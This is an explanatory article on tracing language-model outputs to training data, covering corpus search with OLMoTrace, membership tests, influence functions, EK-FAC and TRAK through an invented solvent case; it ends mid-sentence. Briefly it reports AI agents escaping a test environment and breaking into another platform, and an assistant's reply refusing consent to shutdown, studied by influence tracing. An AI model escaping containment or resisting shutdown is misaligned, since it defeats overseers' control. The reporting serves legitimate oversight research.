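# Tracing AI Outputs to Their Sources as a Tool of Oversight

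## What it means to trace an output to its source

Tracing an AI output to its source means working out which documents contain the same words as a language model's text, which documents shaped it, or which model or person originally wrote it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers make one by adjusting it on an enormous collection of documents, called the corpus. Training data attribution is the part of the subject that deals with those documents. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as measuring how much each piece of training data influences the model's behavior.

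A regulator may need to know how hazardous instructions got into a public chatbot, and a novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. To answer either question, an investigator therefore has to reconstruct the link from other evidence.

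### How training works

A developer first splits all text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using its weights (also called parameters), which are a fixed set of numbers. A small current model has about seven billion of them. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

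Training compares each prediction with the token that comes next in the document. The loss measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the true token a little more probable.

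In practice the program handles a batch of many texts at once. In its simplest form, one update is

θ_new = θ_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

where θ stands for all the weights, g₁ to g_B are the gradients from the B texts in the batch, and η is a small constant, the learning rate.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of the scale of training, because the institute published the data and code along with the weights. Each model was trained in several stages, all of which changed the same weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining, the first and largest stage, used 5.93 trillion tokens of general text for the seven-billion-weight version. At about four million tokens to a batch, that comes to nearly one and a half million updates. The team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics,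 code and question answering, and on 50 billion more that included many long documents. After that came fine-tuning on much smaller sets of example conversations and of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

### Why the link disappears

Tracing an output to its source is difficult because training adds each batch's update to the weights, and the finished weights are only the total. Nobody can work out from that total what each batch contributed, just as somebody who knows only that a restaurant bill came to $90 cannot work out who ordered what.

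A developer could save the gradient from every training document, but one gradient for a seven-billion-weight model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a corpus of three billion documents would need some 42 billion gigabytes. Even that archive would not show a document's full effect, because each training update depends on all the updates before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*. A document from the first week changes the weights, which changes the gradient of every later document. Training is also partly random, because the program draws batches in random order and parallel hardware adds further randomness. Bourtoule and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data can differ, and that models trained on different data can have the same weights.

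A model's weights also have too little room to store copies of all its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, seven billion weights hold roughly 3 gigabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining data at 23.7 terabytes, about 7,500 times as much. The comparison is rough, because text compresses well and the largest model in the experiments had only 1.5 billion weights, but compression will not shrink text thousands of times. Most documents can survive only by contributing to patterns that many documents share. Some passages do survive nearly word for word, which researchers call memorization.

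### Four questions about one paragraph

Suppose somebody asks a chat model how to store ostrelline, a solvent invented for this example. One paragraph of the 200-word reply, on storage temperature, ventilation and spills, closely resembles a passage in a safety manual that the manufacturer gives only to licensed handlers. The manufacturer complains, and an investigator has to explain the resemblance.

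The first step is to rule out that the manual was in the model's input. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between data that shapes an answer through training and data that shapes it through the input at the time of the answer. Even if the model had no web search and nobody pasted the manual into the conversation, the question "Where did the paragraph come from?" can mean four different things.

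A search can show whether a text occurs in the corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a reply and 3.2 billion training documents in under five seconds. A search might turn up the ostrelline manual, a trade newsletter that reprinted the page, or four hundred other manuals with the same stock sentences. Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a match as a cause. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of safety manuals may well produce "store in a cool, well-ventilated place" without having seen this one. Searching by meaning has the same limitation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that ranks training documents by their similarity to the output in the model's own internal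 representation, and it expressly disclaims causation. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls both kinds of match corroborative attribution and distinguishes them from contributive attribution, which concerns causes.

*Did this document cause the output?* Here the investigator wants a counterfactual: what would the model have written if the manual had not been in the training data? Let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the disputed paragraph. Then

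influence of the manual = f(θ) − f(θ₋manual)

where θ₋manual stands for the weights after training on everything except the manual. A large positive number means that the manual made the paragraph much more likely. The direct way to get it is to train again, but the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. Nobody will spend that on each suspect document, and so researchers estimate the difference from gradients, with influence functions among other methods.

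This definition causes a problem when a source has been copied. If the newsletter reprinted the page, removing the manual alone may change almost nothing, even though every copy descends from it, so an investigator who suspects copies has to remove them as a group. Repetition also makes the estimates worse. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that repeated documents and distractors both consistently degraded existing methods on a benchmark with known answers. The most influential documents may also look unconnected to the output, as Wührl and colleagues observe, which makes them hard to present to anyone who expects a resemblance.

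*Was this document used at all?* This may be the only question that matters to the manufacturer, since training on a restricted manual could be a breach regardless of what the model later wrote. Wührl and colleagues treat use in any capacity as a separate criterion, which a document can meet without resembling the output or causally influencing it. A document that influenced the output through training must have been used, but most used documents have no noticeable influence on a given reply.

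With good training records, an investigator can look up whether a model trained on a document. A developer may collect a document without training on it. The Olmo 3 team, for example, gathered a pool of 9 trillion tokens, chose a mix of 5.9 trillion for pretraining, and stopped the larger model's pretraining at 5.5 trillion. Without records, an outsider needs a membership test, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for these tests to be reliable on the average text.

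One kind of tracing looks for the model or person that made a text. The manufacturer may have only a text file, which could have come from another company's model or from an employee who typed it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) separates this search for the model from the search for its training data. The search for the model relies on evidence such as an output watermark (a statistical pattern in word choice that a key holder can detect) or a content credential (a signed record attached to a file), neither of which shows whether the manual was in a training corpus. The two searches overlap when a developer trains one model on another's outputs, because the manual's contents may have reached the new model that way without its developer ever holding a copy.

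### Who can answer them

Auditors usually sort access by how far into the model they can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading replies), grey-box access (which adds information such as token probabilities) and white-box access (full access to activations and gradients). This scale leaves out training data, the most important item for tracing. White-box access typically does not include it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, so an auditor with every weight may still be unable to run a simple text search of the data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts data and documentation in a separate category, outside-the-box access.

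| Question | What an answer requires | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this text occur in the corpus? | The corpus and a search index | The developer; everyone, if the corpus is public; an auditor by agreement; a court by order |
| Did this document cause the output? | The corpus, the weights and a good deal of computing power | The developer; outside researchers, for fully open models; a court only through an expert with the developer's materials |
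| Was this document used at all? | Training records; failing those, the document plus token probabilities or chat access, or the secret key to a mark hidden in the document | The developer has the records; the data owner has the document, chat access and any key; some auditors get token probabilities; a court can order disclosure |
| Which model or person made this text? | The text plus the secret key to a watermark, or a file with its signed record intact | The developer has the key for its own models; whoever holds the original file has the record, which may be the data owner, an auditor or a court |

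In practice, outsiders mostly have access only to the chat window. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators are often restricted to black-box access and have days rather than weeks to work. In their scheme, only the highest level of disclosure includes controlled querying of the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies are most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year.

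Even after a serious incident, outside investigators may get little access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, recount that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

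### Reading a test result

Several of these methods produce a score, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often cases without the property being tested for score as high. Suppose the investigator has a membership test whose score rises when the model gives a text unusually high probability. She runs it on 1,000 comparable manuals known not to be in the training data, and it flags 10 of them at her chosen cutoff. Its false positive rate, the share of cases without the property that it wrongly flags, is 1 percent.

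The ostrelline manual then scores higher than all but 4 of the 1,000 comparison manuals. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the manual had not been used. If we count the ostrelline manual itself, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.005. This is fairly strong evidence that the manual was used, provided that the comparison manuals are comparable to it.

The test result does not mean there is a 99.5 percent probability that the developer used the manual. Suppose the same test is run on 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. If it correctly flags 60 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, there are 60 correct flags and 99 false ones, so the developer probably did not use a given flagged document.

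### Rewording and further training

Evidence that looks solid in a controlled experiment can fail once somebody rewords the text or trains the model further. People do both in ordinary use, without intending to hide the source.

Rewording hurts text search before it hurts other tracing methods. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests the search tool from Liu and colleagues on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that appear in many documents. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It scored higher than the rival on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name.

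A model can learn a fact from paraphrases alone, in which case a search for the original wording would find nothing. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining an earlier Olmo model and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times verbatim, 100 updates apart, and others appeared in a new paraphrase each time. Each appearance raised the probability of the planted facts, and the gain then began to fade. Verbatim repeats produced a larger gain that faded faster, and by the end of the run, at update 2,000, the two groups were at a similar level.

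To track the fading, Chang and colleagues measured the share of the gain that remained t updates after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ_t − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log probability of the planted fact. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the gain is gone. The decline followed a power law, steep at first and then ever slower. In the ostrelline case, the trace of a manual used early in pretraining has had far longer to fade than that of one used in the last week. If a customer later fine-tunes the model on its own support chats, the trace in the weights may weaken further. A search of the original corpus will still find the manual, but the investigator also has to find out which model the customer started from and search the support chats.

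## Searching the training data for matching text

The most direct way to look for an output's source is to search the training data for the same words. OLMoTrace, a search tool from Liu and colleagues, has done this for the Allen Institute's models since April 2025. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens.

### How OLMoTrace works

Scanning 4.6 trillion tokens afresh for every reply would take far too long, so the institute sorts the text once, in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe the search engine that OLMoTrace runs on. Its index is a suffix array, which they illustrate with the string "aabaca". A suffix is everything from a given position to the end, so this string has six. In alphabetical order they are

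a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca

and the suffix array is the list of their starting positions in that order: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Wherever a search term occurs, a suffix begins with it, and sorting puts all those suffixes side by side. The four that begin with "a" form one block, and a program can count them by finding the two ends of the block. It does so by repeatedly halving the range, as one does with a paper dictionary, which takes about 40 steps for hundreds of billions of tokens. The index needs 7 bytes per token (2 for the token, 5 for the position), or about 32 terabytes for the Olmo 2 data.

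A whole reply rarely occurs in the corpus, so OLMoTrace looks for the longest piece that does, starting from each token. Each starting position needs only one lookup in the sorted list of suffixes, because no suffix can share a longer beginning with the text than one of the two neighbours of the place where the text would be inserted. For example, if the corpus is "aabaca" and the reply is "abb", the reply would fall between "abaca" and "aca". The first of these shares two letters with the reply, so the longest match is "ab". The program then drops every match that lies inside a longer one. It also requires matches to consist of whole words and not to run past a full stop or a line break.

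Most of the remaining matches are trivial, so the tool scores each one by how rare its tokens are:

score = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) is the share of the corpus that consists of token t. It keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens of the reply. Ten words that each make up 1 percent of the corpus score 10⁻²⁰, while five words that each make up one in 100,000 score 10⁻²⁵, so the shorter but rarer phrase ranks first. The formula treats words as independent of each other. A stock phrase can therefore still get through if it contains unusual words, such as "flammable" and "ventilated".

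For each match it has kept, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight. Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, a standard keyword score that is higher when a document shares more words with the query, especially rare ones. The query is the user's question together with the reply. Liu and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on 98 conversations with replies averaging 458 tokens, and finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

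Suppose the developer lets the investigator run such a tool on the ostrelline reply, which is about 260 tokens long. The tool keeps 13 matches. One is "ostrelline must stay below 9 °C", which occurs only in the manual and in the newsletter that reprinted it, and she sees both. Another is "store in a cool, well-ventilated place", which occurs in the manual and 400 other documents. The tool shows her ten of those 401 documents, so the manual has a 2.5 percent chance of being among them. If she wants to know whether the manual is in the corpus, she should search for unusual sentences from the manual itself.

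She should also be careful with long highlights. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) explains that a highlighted passage may not occur in any single document, because the tool may have joined overlapping matches from different ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses its own version of the tool, SimpleTrace, which avoids this by joining two matches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. Both tools found the same longest match in all 19,080 lookups.

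Liu and colleagues also checked whether the documents were on topic. A human expert rated the top five for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The team then had GPT-4o rate the same version of the tool, which gave averages of 1.73 and 1.28, and used its ratings to improve the settings. The final version scored 1.82 and 1.50, but GPT-4o still rated more than a third of the first-ranked documents below 2, meaning that they were too general or about something else. The final scores are probably slightly too high, since the team picked the settings that raised them.

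### What a match proves

An exact match proves that the words are in the indexed corpus. Barmina and colleagues gave SimpleTrace 360 passages copied from three corpora, and it found the text every time. It returned the source document in 357 cases, and in the other three the passage occurred in more than ten documents. If the search finds the ostrelline manual itself, and the index holds only the developer's training data, the manufacturer knows that the developer trained on the manual.

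The match does not show that this copy of the manual caused the paragraph, and there may be many other copies. Barmina and colleagues found that when Olmo 3 produced long matches with its pretraining data, the first 50 tokens of a match typically occurred between 18 and 71 times in the corpus, depending on how they prompted the model. A search treats all those copies alike, so separating their effects requires an estimate of influence.

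A short match may not point to any source, because people often write the same short sequences of words. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped heavily with a set of human-written test texts from a corpus of 360 billion tokens, then searched the remaining documents for sequences from those texts. At no fewer than half of the positions in the test texts, the six preceding tokens appeared in the corpus in the same order.

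Whole sentences can match too. Barmina and colleagues searched Olmo 3's pretraining data for 2,000 everyday English sentences from an online collection written by volunteers, and found 826 of them in full. Some of these matches may come from copies of the collection itself. None of the sentences they used as prompts occurred whole in the training data, but those sentences still contained matching stretches that averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens and reached 49 tokens at the longest.

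For this reason they count a match as long only if it has at least 50 tokens, though they have not calibrated that threshold on comparable text from outside the training data. It may be too low for safety manuals, which repeat whole paragraphs of standard first-aid advice. The investigator could set her own threshold by running the search on manuals written after the model's training ended and seeing how long the matches get.

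She also has to look at which words matched. *One Model, Many Morals (2025)* applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by Olmo 2 and found that the matches were concentrated in the reasoning around the judgment rather than the judgment itself. Similarly, a highlight in the ostrelline reply might cover a sentence's standard wording but not the storage temperature, the part specific to the manual.

### When the model rewords its source

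Suppose the manual contains "Keep sealed drums below 9 °C in a ventilated steel cabinet, away from oxidisers", and the reply contains "Sealed drums belong in a ventilated steel cabinet, well away from oxidisers and no warmer than 9 °C". The facts are all the same, but the longest run of words the two share is "in a ventilated steel cabinet", which is about as long as a chance match.

One remedy is to let the search accept similar words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. It builds variants of the query one word at a time and drops each variant as soon as it no longer occurs in the corpus, which keeps the number of combinations manageable. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95 percent of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

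The team tested the looser search on 2,564 questions from AI benchmarks, looking for any that had leaked into training data. Exact search flagged 338, and the looser search flagged 36 more. The team read those 36 and found that 29 were real leaks, mostly with small changes such as an added comma or different numbers. But the looser search cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it keeps to the word order of the query, so it would probably miss the rearranged ostrelline sentence. It also rates "olympics silver medalist" as 85 percent similar to "olympics gold medalist", which is a serious error for anyone tracing a fact.

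Keyword search methods such as BM25 ignore word order. BM25 can find the reworded sentence because "drums", "ventilated", "cabinet" and "oxidisers" are still there. On a paraphrase-detection test by Yoneda and colleagues, BM25 scored 82.8, compared with 84.3 for their own program and 65.5 for exact search. But BM25 doesn't match "drums" with "barrels", and it would give a high score to a document that warns against keeping ostrelline in a steel cabinet, since the words are the same.

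Embedding search compares meanings. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, and the search ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and that of the query:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Embedding search can match "drums" with "barrels", but it mainly picks up the topic. A shipping form for ostrelline might rank above the manual, and a single vector for a forty-page document holds little information about one temperature on page 12. Embedding search also returns the nearest documents even if the true source is not in the corpus, whereas an exact search can return nothing.

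### A test with invented articles

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how often such methods find the right document when the wording offers few clues. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, so that no model could know the facts from earlier training. They then continued pretraining nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. Finally, they asked each model questions that were not in the training text but had short answers in the articles.

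Some rewritten versions were paraphrases and others set the same facts in a new context, and both kinds counted as correct sources. The team also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name, style and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. Anti-documents never counted as correct, but a method that recognizes only the topic will rank them high.

The team asked each question plainly and in four altered forms: with its wording disguised, within a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and indirectly. They measured Recall@10, the percentage of replies with at least one correct source among the ten top-ranked documents. The table gives averages over the nine models.

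| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Disguised wording | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column favors the existing methods, because Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven separately for each model and each form of question. An investigator would have to choose one beforehand, and the best choice varies a great deal. For one Llama model with 8 billion weights, a standard embedding search called BGE scored 4.3 on plain questions when it used only the answer, and 33.3 when it also used the question. On disguised questions, it scored 37.3 with the answer alone and 13.4 with both.

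The gain from adding a plain question is also less impressive than it looks, because the team wrote each question from an article. The question therefore points to that article regardless of what the model used to answer it.

MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two texts share, scored between 0.0 and 0.5 throughout, about the same as picking ten articles at random. But MinHash is a poor proxy for OLMoTrace because it compares a whole short answer with a whole article, so the overlap is tiny even if the article contains every word of the answer. None of the eleven methods was an exact phrase search or BM25.

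SteerFuse and ScoringModel are the team's own methods. SteerFuse combines embedding search with a comparison inside the model, between its average internal state while reading a document and the vectors its output layer uses for the words of the answer. About 96 percent of what the combination gained came from the embedding search. ScoringModel is a small network that the team trained on replies with known sources, using the loss

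L = −log [ exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D)) ]

where s is the network's score for a reply r and a document, D⁺ is a correct source, and the sum runs over wrong documents, including anti-documents. The loss falls as the correct source pulls ahead of the wrong ones. ScoringModel beat the best existing method in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question form.

It was trained on 80 percent of the articles and tested on the rest. An investigator studying a commercial chatbot will rarely have thousands of replies with known sources to train on. She will also have to search billions of documents rather than a few thousand, and she cannot assume that the source is among them. The source was always present in this test, so Recall@10 does not measure how often a method would wrongly suggest a document when the real source is missing.

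### After fine-tuning

An index of the pretraining data alone is incomplete for a chat model, so OLMoTrace also covers the later pretraining stage and the post-training data used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The post-training data is 1.6 billion tokens, less than 0.04 percent of the total, but it can matter a good deal. Liu recounts that the 13-billion-weight Olmo 2 model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found post-training examples containing the false date, and the team removed such dates from the data for the 32-billion-weight model.

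The gap can be larger when someone else has trained the model further. Barmina and colleagues examined DFM Decoder, which a Danish project made by continuing to train Comma, an English model, on mostly Danish text. When DFM Decoder wrote without a prompt, 11 percent of its outputs shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the Danish corpus, compared with only 1.9 percent for Comma's original corpus. A search of only the original corpus would have missed most of the long matches.

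Even a complete index does not show which stage of training mattered. Barmina and colleagues left chat models out of their study partly because matches with the pretraining data would mix the effects of pretraining and later training. The stage OLMoTrace lists for a document can also be misleading. To avoid duplicates, Liu and colleagues excluded mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data from the index, so a document used in both stages appears only under pretraining. If the ostrelline manual was in the pretraining data and a support chat quoting it was in the fine-tuning data, the investigator may see both in her results. Their order will depend on how many keywords each shares with the question and the reply, not on how much either changed the model.

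## Estimating which training documents influenced an output

A text search may show that the ostrelline manual is in the corpus, but not whether the reply depends on it. That dependence is the manual's influence, f(θ) − f(θ₋manual), where f is the log probability of the disputed paragraph, θ is the model's parameters, and θ₋manual is the parameters after training without the manual. Retraining without the manual would measure the influence directly, but it would take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to check its influence estimates by retraining.

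Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how much one data point changes a fitted model, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Most of the methods below either approximate their formula or try to avoid calculating the term that takes the most computation.

### The formula

Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on a document z for a model with weights θ, and let L(θ) be the average loss over all n training documents. Suppose training has found the weights that minimize L. Now add ε · ℓ(z, θ) to L for one training document z. Setting ε = −1/n removes the document, because the added term cancels its share of the average. As ε goes from 0 to −1/n, the document's contribution gradually shrinks to zero, and the weights that minimize the new loss, θ(ε), change with it.

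At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the document's gradient, and H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of L with a row and a column for every weight. H measures how sharply the loss curves, and multiplying by its inverse H⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by that curvature. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights, so removing one document changes them only a little.

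The last step is to follow this slope in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n, then convert the change in the weights into a change in the output by means of ∇f, the gradient of the output:

influence of z = f(θ) − f(θ₋z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. Deng and colleagues derive the same expression with the opposite sign because they measure the change from removing the document. An investigator can compute H⁻¹∇f once for the disputed paragraph and compare it with each document's gradient, without retraining the model.

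### A worked example

Fitting a model with a single weight, y = θx, to the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7) by minimizing the sum of the squared errors ½(y − θx)² gives a θ equal to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 29/14, or about 2.071.

The line predicts 6.214 at x = 3, so its error on the point (3, 7) is 0.786. The gradient of that point's loss is −3 × 0.786 = −2.357. The Hessian is the average of x², or 14/3, so (1/n)H⁻¹ is 1/14. The estimated change in θ from removing the point is −2.357/14 = −0.168, which gives θ = 1.903. Refitting the line to the other two points gives θ = 1.600.

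| Point removed | θ after refitting | θ by the formula | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.0769 | 2.0765 | +0.0055 | +0.0051 |
| (2, 3) | 2.300 | 2.235 | +0.229 | +0.163 |
| (3, 7) | 1.600 | 1.903 | −0.471 | −0.168 |

The estimate is almost exact for the first point but far too small for the third. The formula gives the second and third points about equal influence, but the third has twice as much as the second.

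The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, although removing a point also removes its share of the curvature. The third point supplies 9 of the 14 units, and dividing −2.357 by the remaining 5 gives the exact answer, −0.471. For a straight line, dividing the estimate by 1 − x²/Σx² therefore corrects it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar correction for logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes or no.

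The plain formula's error is small for a typical document, which supplies very little of the curvature because it is one among billions. The ostrelline manual is more like the third point. If hardly anything else in the corpus mentions ostrelline, the manual may supply much of the curvature in the directions that affect the reply, and the formula may badly understate its influence.

Copies make this worse. Suppose the data contain (3, 7) twice, just as the corpus contains both the manual and the newsletter that reprinted it. The fitted θ is then 2.174. The usual way to estimate a group's influence is to add up the individual scores, which here predicts a θ of 2.049 without the two copies. The true value is again 1.600, so the estimate captures only about a fifth of the change.

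Memorized text poses a related problem. Deng and colleagues cite Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument that influence functions rank documents as uninfluential when the model predicts them confidently. A model that has memorized the manual has almost no loss on it, so the manual's gradient and score are close to zero, even if the loss is low only because the manual was in the training data.

### Replacing the Hessian

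For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries, which would fill about 98 billion gigabytes at two bytes each. Even if it could be stored, it would usually have no inverse. Many settings of a large network's weights give the same loss, so the curvature is zero in some directions and the formula amounts to dividing by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be negative in other directions.

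The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton Hessian G approximates H and never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small positive amount λ to the curvature in every direction, so no direction has zero curvature.

This also changes what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that for a large network, the result matches retraining poorly. It is closer to the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit the document slightly better or worse, with a penalty that keeps its weights and outputs close to their original values. The manufacturer wants to know what the model would have written if it had never seen the manual, and removing the manual from training is a much bigger change than that adjustment.

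G is as large as H, but the formula uses only the product of G's inverse and a gradient. An older method called LiSSA approximates that product in small steps, often thousands per output, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, and its matrix would still have 4.5 million billion entries. But at each token, the gradient for a weight is the product of two numbers: the activation (the signal coming into the weight) and the error signal at its output. If activations and error signals are treated as independent of each other, the matrix splits into two much smaller ones:

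G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A holds the average products of pairs of activations, and S holds the same for pairs of error signals. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of A by the whole matrix S. Together A and S have only 285 million entries, and because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, a computer can invert them separately.

The assumption of independence is crude, so EK-FAC partly corrects for it. It keeps the directions given by the eigenvectors of A and S, but measures the average squared gradient along each of the 67 million directions and uses these averages as the curvatures. It then adds λ to each curvature and divides by the result. For this layer, the approximation takes about five times as much memory as the weights. It only has to be fitted once per model, and after that each new output needs only matrix multiplications.

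### Anthropic's 2023 study

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Researchers had previously used influence functions on models with at most 300 million weights.

EK-FAC made the Hessian manageable, but computing the documents' gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would still have taken as much compute as pretraining, and the team would have had to repeat it for every output. They tried two ways to reduce this work. One was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and reply, according to a variant of the BM25 keyword search. This takes little compute, but it misses any passage that influenced the reply without sharing its vocabulary.

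The other was to handle many outputs at once. The team compressed the outputs' gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all the compressed ones. They estimated that, for most outputs, scanning about 5 million unfiltered passages would find as many highly influential ones as the keyword filter did. They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the corpus.

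The study's best-known finding is that influential passages were more abstractly related to the output in larger models. One test examined an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about subjects such as Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal talks to the crew as they prepare to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that when the team translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, the same English passages still influenced the output, much more strongly in larger models.

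If this pattern holds for current models, a text search will miss many of the documents that shape an answer. Some caution is needed because the examples from Grosse and colleagues leave out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, but the team could not tell whether they were errors or real influences.

No single passage had much influence on an output. For the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. In the eight cases the team plotted for the largest model, no passage's influence reached 1, the level at which one extra copy would make the whole reply about 2.7 times as likely. One document is therefore unlikely to stand out to an investigator the way an exact text match does. A reply about a substance that only two documents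 mention could be an exception.

A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply. A safety sheet that reads "Keep below 9 °C in a steel cabinet: ostrelline" might therefore score close to zero for a question about how to store ostrelline, even though the sheet contains the answer.

The study covered only pretrained models, so it shows which passages made a reply possible but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it. It also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends EK-FAC to fine-tuned models. It found that leaving out the attention layers lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 on a very small model.

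### Shrinking the gradients: TRAK

TRAK shrinks the gradients themselves by multiplying each one by a fixed random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. At 10,000 numbers per document, the gradients of three billion documents would take up about 60,000 gigabytes, compared with 42 billion gigabytes if stored in full.

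In its basic form for a yes-or-no classifier, the score of training example i for an output z is

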